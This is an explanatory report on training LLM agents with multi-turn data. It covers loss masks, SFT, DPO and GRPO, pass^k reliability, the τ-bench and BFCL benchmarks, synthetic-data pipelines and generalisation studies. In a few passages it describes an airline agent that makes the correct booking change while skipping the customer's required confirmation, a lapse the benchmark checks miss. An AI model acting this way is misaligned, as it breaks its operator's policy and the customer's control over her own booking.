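# Multi-turn training data and instruction following: do they make language-model agents more reliable in long interactions?

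## What are multi-turn training data, and what does reliability mean for an agent?

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text. It becomes an agent when it works on a task over several steps, calling software tools, running code or exchanging messages with a user. The simplest training example is one request with one good reply. Multi-turn training data cover a whole conversation or task. They are called multi-turn alignment data when they show or reward the wanted behaviour from beginning to end. AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark study, proposed improving agents with such data and better instruction following.

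### One task from start to finish

Take an agent that works for an airline's customer service. It starts with a written policy that requires it to state the price of any change and wait for a clear yes before it alters a booking. A customer writes that she wants to move her Friday flight to Saturday and does not want a connection. The agent calls one tool to fetch her booking and another to search Saturday's flights. The search returns five flights, two of them non-stop, and the agent sends her those two with their prices. She picks the morning one. The agent states the total and asks her to confirm. When she agrees, it calls the tool that rewrites the booking, then tells her that the change has gone through.

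A step is a tool call and its result. A user turn is a message from the customer. This conversation has three steps and three user turns, but the numbers match only by chance, since the agent took two steps after her first message and none after her second. In many papers, "turn" means a step. A trajectory is the full record of the attempt, with all messages, actions and results in order.

The customer's wish for a non-stop flight and the airline's rule about confirmation are both constraints, meaning instructions that stay in force over later replies. Both were given at the start and mattered several messages later. An agent that handles each message sensibly on its own can still fail this task by offering a connecting flight once the search results have pushed the customer's first message far back in the text.

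### Three ways to train a model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, so that the probabilities shift in a desired direction.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example replies written by people or by another model. Developers adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens of those replies more probable. They don't train the model to predict the user's request. A technical handbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), explains that the model has to answer questions, not predict them, and that training on the requests as well can lead it to memorise prompts.

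Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better and one worse, and widens the gap between their probabilities in favour of the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, measures that gap against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the trained model from drifting far from it. The worse reply also gives the model an example of what to avoid, which a good example alone cannot do. Both replies can be whole trajectories. *TriPhysBench* (2026), a study of agents that solve physical problems, describes a two-stage recipe of this kind, with SFT on complete solutions followed by DPO on chosen and rejected attempts by the resulting model. The opening text that both attempts share cancels out in the DPO calculation.

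In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, called rollouts, and a scoring rule gives each a reward, for instance 1 if the booking is right and 0 if it is not. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model try the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.75, so a success lies 0.25 above it and a failure 0.75 below. RL doesn't require anyone to write example answers, but it does require tasks, working tools and, for conversations, a user. That user is generally a second language model, called a user simulator.

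These methods differ in the data they can use. SFT and DPO learn from fixed examples, so a developer can train on trajectories recorded months earlier from a stronger model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, warns that GRPO cannot use such recordings. GRPO's update rule divides the probability that the model now gives a token by the probability it gave that token when it produced the attempt. That ratio doesn't have its intended meaning if another model wrote the text. RL of this type therefore needs on-policy data, which are trajectories produced by the model being trained.

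### When the example is a whole conversation

A trajectory reaches the training program as one long string of tokens with several writers. The airline wrote the policy, the customer wrote her messages, the booking system returned the flight list, and the model produced the rest. Developers separate these with a loss mask, which marks every token with a 1 (train on it) or a 0 (only read it). Applied to the flight change, the scheme in *What Broke & Why* looks like this:

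| Text in the trajectory | Where it came from | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Airline policy and tool descriptions | Developer | Read only |
| Customer's messages | User | Read only |
| Reasoning before an action | Model | Trained on |
| Tool calls | Model | Trained on |
| Booking record, list of flights | Tools | Read only |
| Messages to the customer | Model | Trained on |

*TriPhysBench* writes out the quantity that SFT makes as small as possible. For one trajectory it is

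loss = − Σ mⱼ · log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) / Σ mⱼ

where x is the input, yⱼ is the token at position j, p is the probability the model gives it after reading everything before it, and mⱼ is its mask value. Because the formula divides by the number of trained tokens, a long trajectory weighs no more in the total than a short one.

The model still reads tokens with a mask of 0, but it isn't trained to predict them. In this example, it reads the flight list, which it needs to choose a flight. Without the mask, the model would also learn to write flight lists, and an agent trained this way may invent a result when it should wait for one. A mistake in the mask does more damage in agent training than in ordinary chat training because, as *What Broke & Why* points out, most of the tokens in an agent's training examples come from the environment.

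A drawback of this arrangement is that tool results affect the parameters only through what the model wrote afterwards. *ACC* (2026), a paper on training models to use long texts, splits the loss into one term per step and shows that every term except the last concerns only the local choice of reasoning and tool call. If a detail in an early search result never influenced a later action in the recording, the training does almost nothing to teach the model to retain details of that kind.

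Unlike single exchanges, conversations give the model examples of how to act at different points in an interaction. The flight change yields six pieces of text to imitate, three tool calls and three messages to the customer, each with a different history before it. When the agent picks out the non-stop flights, two tool results have already come after the customer's request. Single exchanges contain no examples of an agent still following a constraint after an interval like that.

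### Average success and repeated success

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, and a customer may phrase the same request in many ways, so an agent can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. Reliability, in the narrow sense, is how consistently an agent succeeds on repeats of the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it more broadly. They draw on aviation and nuclear engineering and count four dimensions: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm from failures. Their criticism of the usual measure, average success rate, also applies to the narrow sense, because the average can be the same for an agent that always fails on certain tasks and one that fails equally often but at random. Across 15 models and two benchmarks,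 they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Two measures with confusingly similar names make the difference visible. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, which came in with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. To estimate them, a tester runs the task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c:

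pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The estimate of pass^k is thus the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes, and the estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one success. The tester then averages each estimate over all tasks in the benchmark.

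Suppose an agent changes the flight correctly in 6 of 8 trials. Pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight trials and 15 ways to pick four of the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures every group of four includes a success. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give about 0.32, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average when the success rate is itself estimated from a few trials. The counting formula corrects for this. An agent whose true rate is 0.75 will sometimes score 8 out of 8 (pass^4 of 1) and sometimes 5 out of 8 (about 0.07), but over many tasks these estimates average out to its true pass^4 of about 0.32.

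The table compares two agents with the same average success rate, using their true success rates. The last row uses the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, which is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, averaged over tasks.

| Measure | Solves the same three quarters of tasks every time | Solves every task three quarters of the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 (equal to pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
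| pass^4 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| pass@4 | 0.75 | 0.996 |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.25 |

Which agent is better depends on the use. A programmer with a good automatic test can run the erratic agent four times and keep an attempt that passes, so pass@4 describes what the programmer gets. An airline's customers each get one attempt, so the airline would prefer the steady agent, whose failures it can learn to recognise and hand to a person.

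Even an agent that fails every task every time scores 1 for consistency, so Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, report both the ordinary success rate and the ratio of pass^3 to it. For three recent models on English customer-service tasks, the success rate averaged 0.62 and the ratio 0.66. When they translated the whole task environment into five other languages, the weakest of the three models had a slightly higher ratio (0.63) than the other two (0.62 and 0.59). It solved fewer tasks but was about as consistent as the others on those it could solve.

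### How errors compound

The more steps a task has, the less likely an agent is to complete it without error. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p^t. At 99% per step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, and less than a 2% chance of doing so four times in a row. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to some level s. The answer is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With s at one half, an agent at 99% per step manages 69 steps and an agent at 99.9% manages 693. Since a tenfold drop in the error rate allows a task about ten times as long, a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on short tests can matter a good deal on long ones.

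The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the agent never repairs one. Neither assumption holds up well in experiments. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as a task went on, so the formula overestimates success on long tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built from long chains of dependent subtasks, instead reports better results than the formula predicts. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when given them one at a time, so with independent errors it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which does not check every earlier subtask in a chain.

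It is harder to determine how often agents repair their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using a language model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failed runs, the figures exclude errors that agents caught in successful ones.

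### Two families of tests

Much of the evidence on agent training comes from two groups of benchmarks. One is the τ-bench series, which the customer-service software company Sierra began in June 2024, according to its post *𝜏³-Bench*. In every task, a language model plays a customer with a written scenario and has a live conversation with the agent, which has tools, a database and a policy document it must obey. The test then compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave, and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. In the flight change, this would catch a wrong booking but miss an agent that made the right change without waiting for the customer's yes, because the database would look the same either way.

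The original domains are retail and airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. Success rates dropped by around 20% when agents had to guide a user this way instead of controlling every tool themselves. In March 2026 the third version, τ³-bench, added voice calls and a banking domain with 698 documents to search. It also corrected faulty tasks in the older domains, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable. Harbor's registry entry for the test, *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), lists 375 tasks in four domains.

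*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the tool calls themselves. It checks the structure of single calls, meaning the function name and its arguments, without running them, which allowed it to cover thousands of functions. The third version added conversations. The fourth added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to the maintainers' software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

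The multi-turn part of BFCL has 800 items. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) found, from the test's code, that they come from 200 conversations over eight simulated services. Each conversation appears in four variants: plain, with a very long context, with a missing function, and with a missing piece of information. The scoring program runs the agent's calls and compares the resulting state and outputs with those of a reference solution. *Switchcraft* (2026) notes that an agent is not penalized for an error if it recovers before the next user message, but every user turn must pass for the item to count as correct.

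Unlike τ-bench's simulated customers, BFCL's users follow a script and never answer questions. An agent fails an item if it asks for clarification where the reference solution calls a tool. According to *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), the scorer skips turns where information is missing and the agent should ask. The agent therefore gets no credit for a sensible question on those turns, and it is penalized for a wild guess only if the guess leaves the simulated service in the wrong state.

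## How are multi-turn training data made, and what makes them good?

Developers have language models write much of their multi-turn training data because recordings of people working with agents are scarce and paying people to make more is expensive. Asking a model to write a whole conversation at once works badly. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single invented detail can spoil everything after it, and that each message depends on earlier tool results. Its method, developed at Salesforce, first specifies what a correct run has to do, then has two models hold the conversation.

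### From blueprint to trajectory

Prabhakar and colleagues applied APIGen-MT to the retail and airline domains of τ-bench, using the benchmark's own tools, data and policies. The stages below are theirs. The example, like the earlier one, is an invented flight change.

1. A program picks tools by a random walk through a graph, in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the second can use the first one's output. It picks the tools that fetch a booking, search for flights and rewrite the booking. It adds some policy rules, a few booking records and a short description of a customer.
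2. A language model writes the blueprint, which has three parts: an instruction for the customer (move Friday's flight to Saturday, non-stop only), the correct actions (one call that rewrites the booking with a particular flight), and the information the agent must give (the total price). The actions centre on calls that change the database, so the agent can look things up in any order.
3. A program runs the actions in a copy of the airline's system. It rejects calls with wrong names or arguments and records what changed in the database. The policy rules, rewritten as small Python tests, catch actions that are illegal only in combination, such as changing a booking that an earlier action cancelled.
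4. A committee of language models compares the instruction with the recorded change. Each judge gives a 0 or a 1 for correctness, completeness, whether the customer gets the information she wants, and whether the task is plausible and not trivial. The majority decides. In this example, the judges object that Saturday has two non-stop flights and the instruction doesn't say which one she wants.
5. A model summarises the objections, and the generator tries again, up to three times for retail tasks and five for airline tasks. The new instruction says that the customer prefers to leave in the morning, and the committee accepts it.
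6. One model now plays the customer. It sees the instruction but not the tools, and its prompt tells it to reveal only what the moment requires. GPT-4o plays the agent. The customer first asks for a Saturday flight and mentions the non-stop condition only when the agent offers her a connection.
7. A program compares the final database and the agent's messages with the blueprint. Each task gets up to three attempts. If GPT-4o books the connecting flight on the first attempt and the right one on the second, only the second goes into the training set.

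With the feedback loop, 70% of Prabhakar and colleagues' task blueprints passed, against 28% without it. To get longer tasks, they joined blueprints that had passed and had a model write one request covering them all. About two thirds of the simulated conversations then succeeded. The average trajectory has seven tool calls and six user turns. They released 5,000 trajectories, which is a small set for the field. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists others with up to 180,000 examples.

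The last check, like τ-bench's own scoring, doesn't detect when an agent skips the customer's confirmation. The policy tests can't detect this either, because they run on the blueprint's actions before any conversation exists. A model trained on such a trajectory would learn to skip the confirmation.

The simulated customer can also drift from its instruction or give in to the agent. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore had the model playing the customer write four candidate messages each time, score them against the instruction and send the best. They also tried this customer in τ-bench's retail tests. Over five trials, GPT-4o's average success rate rose from 62.8% to 67.0%, and the variance fell from 11.1 to 2.6. So some of the inconsistency attributed to the agent in a test comes from the simulated user.

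### What the xLAM-2 models gained

Prabhakar and colleagues used the trajectories for supervised fine-tuning of Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and called the resulting models xLAM-2. On τ-bench, averaged over both domains, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 56.2% of tasks, compared with 38.2% for the Llama model of that size. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 24.7% to 54.6%. GPT-4o, which had played the agent in the training conversations, scored 52.9%. The trained models can outperform the model that generated their examples because the filter removes that model's failures.

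The gap was wider on BFCL's multi-turn items, where the largest xLAM-2 scored 75.1% and the 8-billion version 69.3%, while GPT-4o scored 41.0% in its function-calling mode. The 70-billion model was also more consistent in the airline domain, with a higher pass^5 than a Claude model that did slightly better on single attempts.

There are two reasons to be cautious about crediting these gains to the new trajectories. The training tasks used the same tools and policies as the τ-bench test, although the customers were new. Prabhakar and colleagues also mixed in other function-calling and agent data, so the comparison with the starting models does not isolate what APIGen-MT contributed. The scores date from spring 2025, and open models have since improved. By that December, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported 81.1% on retail and 63.8% on airline in the successor test, τ²-bench.

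### Working without a live environment

APIGen-MT needs software that runs the agent's calls and tracks their effects. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) notes that real environments give authentic trajectories but take a lot of resources to set up and use, while a model that imitates the environment takes few resources but is prone to hallucination. Some companies also can't give a model access to their systems for security reasons.

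*Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes DiGiT-TC, an IBM method that needs only descriptions of the tools. A model writes the tool calls first and the user's request afterwards, which reverses the usual order. In one example, the first call finds a film's showtimes and the second books a ticket for the earliest one listed. If the request spelled out both steps, the trained model would only have to transcribe them. The program therefore hides some calls at random, so that the user asks only for a ticket and the trained model has to work out that it needs the showtimes first.

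The program has no database to compare, so it uses back translation to check that the request and calls match. A model predicts the calls from the request and the tool descriptions, without seeing the original calls. If the prediction lacks any of the original's basic details, such as the film's title, the program discards the example. A model then makes up the tool results. Finally, the program joins up to ten conversations end to end, which gives 5,000 training examples. It joins them at random, so a later conversation will seldom depend on an earlier one, and the long examples probably give more practice in ignoring old text than in continuing to follow an old instruction.

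Training on these data raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.3% to 35.5% on BFCL's multi-turn items. On τ-bench, its retail score rose from 6.1% to 14.7%, but its airline score fell from 26.0% to 23.0%. Crouse and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using 2,000 examples for each version. The full method scored 28.5% on BFCL, compared with 25.4% without back translation and 24.5% without hidden calls. Removing hidden calls lowered the score most on items with a very long context, from 31.0% to 20.0%.

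Crouse and colleagues expect that a method with access to a suitable live environment would almost certainly beat theirs on tasks that depend on the environment's state. *6GAgentGym* (2026), a study of agents that manage mobile networks, offers some support. Its first training set used prerecorded tool results, which stayed the same whatever the agent had done before. Success rose by 4.8% when the training data also included trajectories in which each action changed the results of later tool calls. Some of the gain may come from having more data.

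### Fitting simulated users to real ones

In APIGen-MT, a general-purpose model plays the customer, using a prompt and a persona. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) points out that models used this way tend to write unusually cooperative and well-organised messages. The paper, by researchers at Meta and three universities, presents AutoInteract, a method that fits the simulated user to logs of real developers working with coding agents.

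The first component is a prompt that describes how developers generally behave. To improve this prompt, a model reads the start of a logged conversation and writes the next user message. A second model compares this message with the developer's actual one and explains the differences, for example in length, intent or reaction to the agent. An automatic optimiser then revises the prompt, leaving the simulator's parameters unchanged, and keeps revisions that score better.

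The second component is a set of user profiles. For each developer in the logs, a model summarises how vague their requests are, how often they object or change the requirements, and how much detail they give. There are too few real developers for large-scale simulation, so a model writes more profiles, which may combine traits only in ways that occur among the real developers.

AutoInteract turns existing programming tasks with automatic tests into conversations. The simulated user sees the solution and the tests so that its requests stay consistent with the task, but it must not reveal them. It may hold back a requirement, add a new one later or report a case in which the program fails. An evaluator keeps a conversation only if it is realistic, leaks nothing and has the right difficulty, which means that the model to be trained scores at most 40% on it and a stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, scores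 at least 70%. If a conversation fails any of these checks, a controller revises the plan for it, up to five times, without changing the task or the user.

One repository task went through three versions. In the first, the user pointed to the code that needed changing, and the weaker model scored 67%. The second version removed that clue but also removed an example file that the solver needed, so the stronger model scored only 67%. The third restored the file without giving away the solution, and the weaker model scored 25% and the stronger model 100%. Over five rounds of revision, the share of accepted conversations rose from 9.4% to 28.1% for algorithm problems and from 26.6% to 50.9% for repository tasks.

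Li and colleagues used the conversations for RL. The model reads everything up to the last user message and writes only the final response, which is rewarded based on the tests. It therefore practises using information from the conversation, but gets no reward for asking questions along the way.

### What each part of AutoInteract contributes

To find out which parts matter, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on versions of the data that each had one part missing. In the version without the multi-turn format, each task arrives as a single request. The version without user models uses one fixed prompt and no profiles. In the version without executable checks, a language model judges the solvers' answers during data generation, instead of the tests being run.

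The first two columns come from LiveCodeBench-Pro, a competitive-programming test, in its original form and in a conversational form that Li and colleagues built. The next three come from SWE-Together, a set of 109 repository tasks with a simulated user, each run twice. "Two-run mean" is the share of tasks whose average score over both runs reaches the pass mark. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Single-turn coding | Multi-turn coding | SWE-Together pass@1 | Two-run mean | SWE-Together pass^2 | Average |
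|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.8 | 23.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 21.0 |
| Full AutoInteract | 42.8 | 43.2 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 34.0 |
| Without multi-turn format | 39.4 | 29.2 | 18.3 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 28.2 |
| Without user models | 39.5 | 42.7 | 20.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 | 32.0 |
| Without executable checks | 28.0 | 34.4 | 18.3 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| Without all of these | 30.7 | 33.7 | 15.1 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 24.7 |

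The average counts each coding test and SWE-Together as one third.

Removing the executable checks hurt performance the most. The model trained without them scored 28.0% on single-turn problems, below the 36.8% it scored before any training. Without the checks, invalid problems can get into the training data, and the difficulty limits are no longer very meaningful.

Removing the multi-turn format lowered the score on multi-turn coding by 14 points, but the format may not account for the whole drop. Li and colleagues also trained the same model on the original programming tasks, which are also single requests, and it scored 36.7% on that test. The model trained on conversations scored 6.5 points higher than that. They also generated the test conversations from the same kinds of scenario as the training data, which may favour AutoInteract.

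The format made no visible difference to repeated success. Without it, the agent solved 14 repository tasks in both runs, compared with 12 with it. Dropping the user models lowered the count from 12 to 9. This fits the idea that varied users make an agent more consistent, but a difference of three tasks is too small to establish it.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored about the same on single-turn problems before and after training (60.9% and 60.8%), but its score on multi-turn problems rose from 37.2% to 50.6%. Its share of repository tasks solved twice rose from 22.9% to 26.6%, whereas training on the original tasks lowered it to 17.4%. However, both AutoInteract models needed more correction from the simulated user after training. The correction effort score rose from 3.78 to 6.58 for the small model and from 2.91 to 3.44 for the large one.

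### How laboratories produce data at scale

Laboratories that release open-weight models build many more tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with RL on about 85,000 agent tasks. Most involve real tools for search or programming, but 4,417 come from 1,827 environments that an agent built automatically. This agent collects data on a subject such as travel, writes tools for using the data, and invents a task with a solution and a program that checks the solution. The solution is allowed to access the data only through the tools. The agent then gradually makes the task harder.

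In one example, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary with no repeated hotel or restaurant and a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

DeepSeek also published an ablation, an experiment that isolates one ingredient of the training. To check that the synthetic tasks were hard enough to be useful, its researchers first tested models on a sample of 50. An earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% and the best closed model solved 62%. The researchers then ran RL on the synthetic tasks alone to study whether the training transferred to other tests. The successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), adapts the V3.2 pipeline to train separate specialist models and then combines more than ten of them into one model.

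*GLM-5* (2026) describes over 10,000 software environments built from real bug reports and fixes in nine programming languages, and thousands of synthetic command-line tasks. For search tasks, GLM-5's developers discard any question that a model without tools answers correctly even once in eight attempts, which removes questions the model can answer from memory.

Strict filters discard a lot of material. Nvidia's data software, described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), turned 50,000 starting points into about 7,000 valid search trajectories for the model Nemotron 3 Super, a yield of 14%.

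The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes two simulators. One generated 161,608 training samples of complex single tasks. The other imitates users who break a goal into parts and reveal them as the conversation goes on. A model trained on the simulated data alone, without dedicated RL, scored 60 points on τ²-bench. Simulation can therefore produce effective training data, but this result doesn't identify which property of the data is responsible for the score.

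### What quality means in practice

Developers who call their data "high-quality" may mean that it has verified outcomes, correct intermediate steps, realistic users, varied tasks, or examples of recovery from mistakes.

The evidence is strongest for verifying outcomes, because AutoInteract's ablation varied the executable checks on their own and they had the largest effect. However, keeping only successful attempts skews the data towards tasks the teacher model could already do.

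An agent can reach the correct outcome through incorrect steps, as the airline agent does when it skips the confirmation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which describes a model that runs on the user's own device, uses the loss mask to exclude from training any part of a trajectory that the developers judge undesirable, even if the agent reached its goal. DiGiT-TC's back translation comes closest to a separate test of whether correct steps matter, since it checks the calls themselves, and removing it lowered the score by about three points.

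A model needs examples of mistakes in its training data to learn to recover from them, but filtering for clean runs tends to remove these examples. GLM-5's developers keep faulty segments in the trajectory and mask them, so that the model reads the mistake but learns to write only the correction. DiGiT-TC creates mistakes by having a model predict a tool call. If the prediction differs from the correct call, the program inserts it, followed by an error message that hints at the solution and then the correct call. In other DiGiT-TC examples, the user leaves out a necessary detail and the agent asks for it. Removing both kinds of example lowered the BFCL score from 28.5% to 23.8%. This was the largest drop among DiGiT-TC's three components, but chance alone can move a score by a point or two on 800 test items, so the ranking of the components is uncertain.

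AutoInteract varied the realism of its simulated users separately and found that it had a small effect on average. That result concerns developers who use coding agents, and airline customers may differ from simulated ones in other ways.

The effect of task variety is harder to assess. The ablations of AutoInteract and DiGiT-TC both draw on a fixed pool of programming tasks or tools, so they can't show what a wider range would add. Developers are nonetheless looking for new sources of tasks. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) derives multi-turn tool-use trajectories directly from ordinary text, so the range of tasks no longer depends on which tools a developer has already defined. It reports significant gains on benchmarks.

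## What does training on recorded interactions gain, and does it carry over to new tasks?

Developers first acted on AgentBench's proposal by fine-tuning models on recorded trajectories. This reliably improves an agent on the kinds of tasks in its training data. The gains on new tasks are smaller and come partly from the ordinary chat conversations that developers add to that data.

### Early gains on seen and unseen tasks

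Within months of AgentBench's release, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 attempt six of the benchmark's tasks for *AgentTuning*, including online shopping, database queries and household chores in a text game called ALFWorld. On five of the tasks they kept only attempts that earned full marks. The sixth, a web task, was so hard that they accepted attempts that earned at least two thirds of full marks. From about 35,000 task instructions, they obtained 1,866 trajectories, or recorded attempts. They then fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on a mix of one part trajectories to four parts general conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

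The largest model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 6% to 86%, above GPT-4's 78%. Zeng and colleagues also tested the models on six kinds of task absent from the training data, such as science experiments and a card game. They then trained more models on only the trajectories or only the conversations. They scaled their overall score so that the models in the main comparison average 1 on every task. GPT-4 scored 2.75 on the seen tasks and 2.13 on the unseen ones.

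| Training data | 7B seen | 7B unseen | 13B seen | 13B unseen | 70B seen | 70B unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Trajectories only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.10 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| Both | 1.96 | 0.67 | 2.11 | 0.78 | 2.55 | 1.40 |

The trajectories account for most of the gain on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did about as well when trained on conversations alone as on conversations and trajectories together, and training on trajectories alone made them far worse than before. Only the 70-billion-parameter model clearly benefited from adding trajectories to conversations, with its score rising from 0.98 to 1.40. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such transfer may need a model above a certain size.

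Part of the improvement came from making fewer basic errors. Zeng and colleagues sorted the failures on three of the seen tasks by their first error and found that Llama 2 often repeated itself or produced actions that the environment couldn't read. The trained models did so much less. Learning to write valid actions helps on any task, seen or unseen, but a newer model that already writes them has less to gain from this training.

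Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built *AgentBank* because they thought six tasks were too few and wanted to avoid the bias towards easy tasks that comes from discarding the teacher's failures. It has 51,287 trajectories from 16 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web use and simulated households. For some tasks, when GPT-4 failed, they showed it the failed attempt and the correct answer, asked it to try again, and ran the new actions to check them. For other tasks, they used a search algorithm to find the right actions or converted existing solutions into trajectories. A language model then wrote the reasoning for each action.

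The training mix was 80% trajectories, 10% conversations and 10% code. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score from 6.2 to 41.6 on seen tasks and from 5.5 to 29.5 on unseen ones. The 13-billion model rose from 9.4 to 50.1 on seen tasks and from 15.7 to 35.5 on unseen ones. On the same unseen tasks, the 13-billion AgentTuning model scored 23.3, less than the 25.6 of Vicuna, a model of the same size fine-tuned on general conversations. The larger collection therefore seems to have produced gains on unseen tasks that chat data could not. However, those tasks belonged to the same five skill areas as the training tasks, so the test measures transfer only between related tasks.

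Contrary to Zeng and colleagues, Song and colleagues found that a model trained only on trajectories still improved on unseen agent tasks. But without general conversations in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 47.7% to 23.1%, which is about chance level. Its rating on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, fell from 6.1 to 2.6.

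In other *AgentBank* experiments, training on more kinds of task improved results on unseen tasks. More trajectories also helped, but results leveled off well before 50,000, especially for the larger model. Removing the written reasoning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 29.5 to 22.8 on unseen tasks, but only from 41.6 to 41.2 on seen ones. Newer starting models, Mistral and Llama 3, gained less from training than Llama 2.

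Gains on unseen tasks can be uneven even when the average rises. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on trajectories from ten environments, which raised its average score on them from 27.7 to 60.5. Its average in four unseen environments rose from 27.2 to 36.2, but nearly all of that gain came from a tool-use test, where its score rose from 40 to 75. It gained about five points on a spreadsheet test and did slightly worse than before on a set of text adventures and a set of planning games. The training data included other tool-use tasks, such as looking up weather and films, so the gains carried over mainly to tests that resembled the training tasks.

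Chen and colleagues then trained the model only on steps that GPT-4o had picked out as critical, such as those where the agent made a plan or corrected itself. These were at most 30% of the steps in each trajectory. The other steps stayed in the model's input. It scored 65.9 on seen environments and 38.4 on unseen ones, slightly better than when it was trained on every step. Copying all of the teacher's behaviour is evidently unnecessary, and copying some of it may make the model worse.

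### When one word changes

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) suspected that many fine-tuned agents had memorised which action follows which observation. They tested Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters trained on two earlier collections of trajectories, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, both of which include the household-chores game ALFWorld. They kept the chores the same but reworded the game's commands, described the new wording in the instructions, and adjusted the game to accept it. An agent that has learned how to do the chores should cope when the game accepts "move to" instead of "go to".

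The table gives success rates, in percent, on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The second column is Meta's chat version of Llama 3, to which Fu and colleagues added no agent training. The last column is their own model, AgentRefine, which was not trained on ALFWorld.

| Wording of commands | Llama 3 chat | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| "clean (item) with" becomes "clean (item) using"; same for "heat" and "cool" | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
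| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| "take (item) from (place)" becomes "from (place) take (item)" | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| No space between an item's name and its number | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

Agent-FLAN's successes fell by two thirds when "using" replaced "with" in three commands. Averaged over the four changes, the two fine-tuned models still solved about 38% of tasks, compared with 21% for the chat model, so the fine-tuned models had learned more than exact wording. But a large part of their advantage depended on commands having the same form as in training.

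For their fifth "perturbation", Fu and colleagues removed all the ALFWorld examples from the two older collections and trained the models again, which is a different experiment from changing the wording. Agent-FLAN's success rate fell from 67.2% to 1.5% and AgentGym's from 61.9% to 5.9%. Only 672 of Agent-FLAN's 34,440 examples came from ALFWorld, so its apparent skill at household chores depended on about 2% of the data. Their reported perturbation averages include this result, which makes the models look more fragile than they do under the wording changes alone.

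### Training on mistakes and their correction

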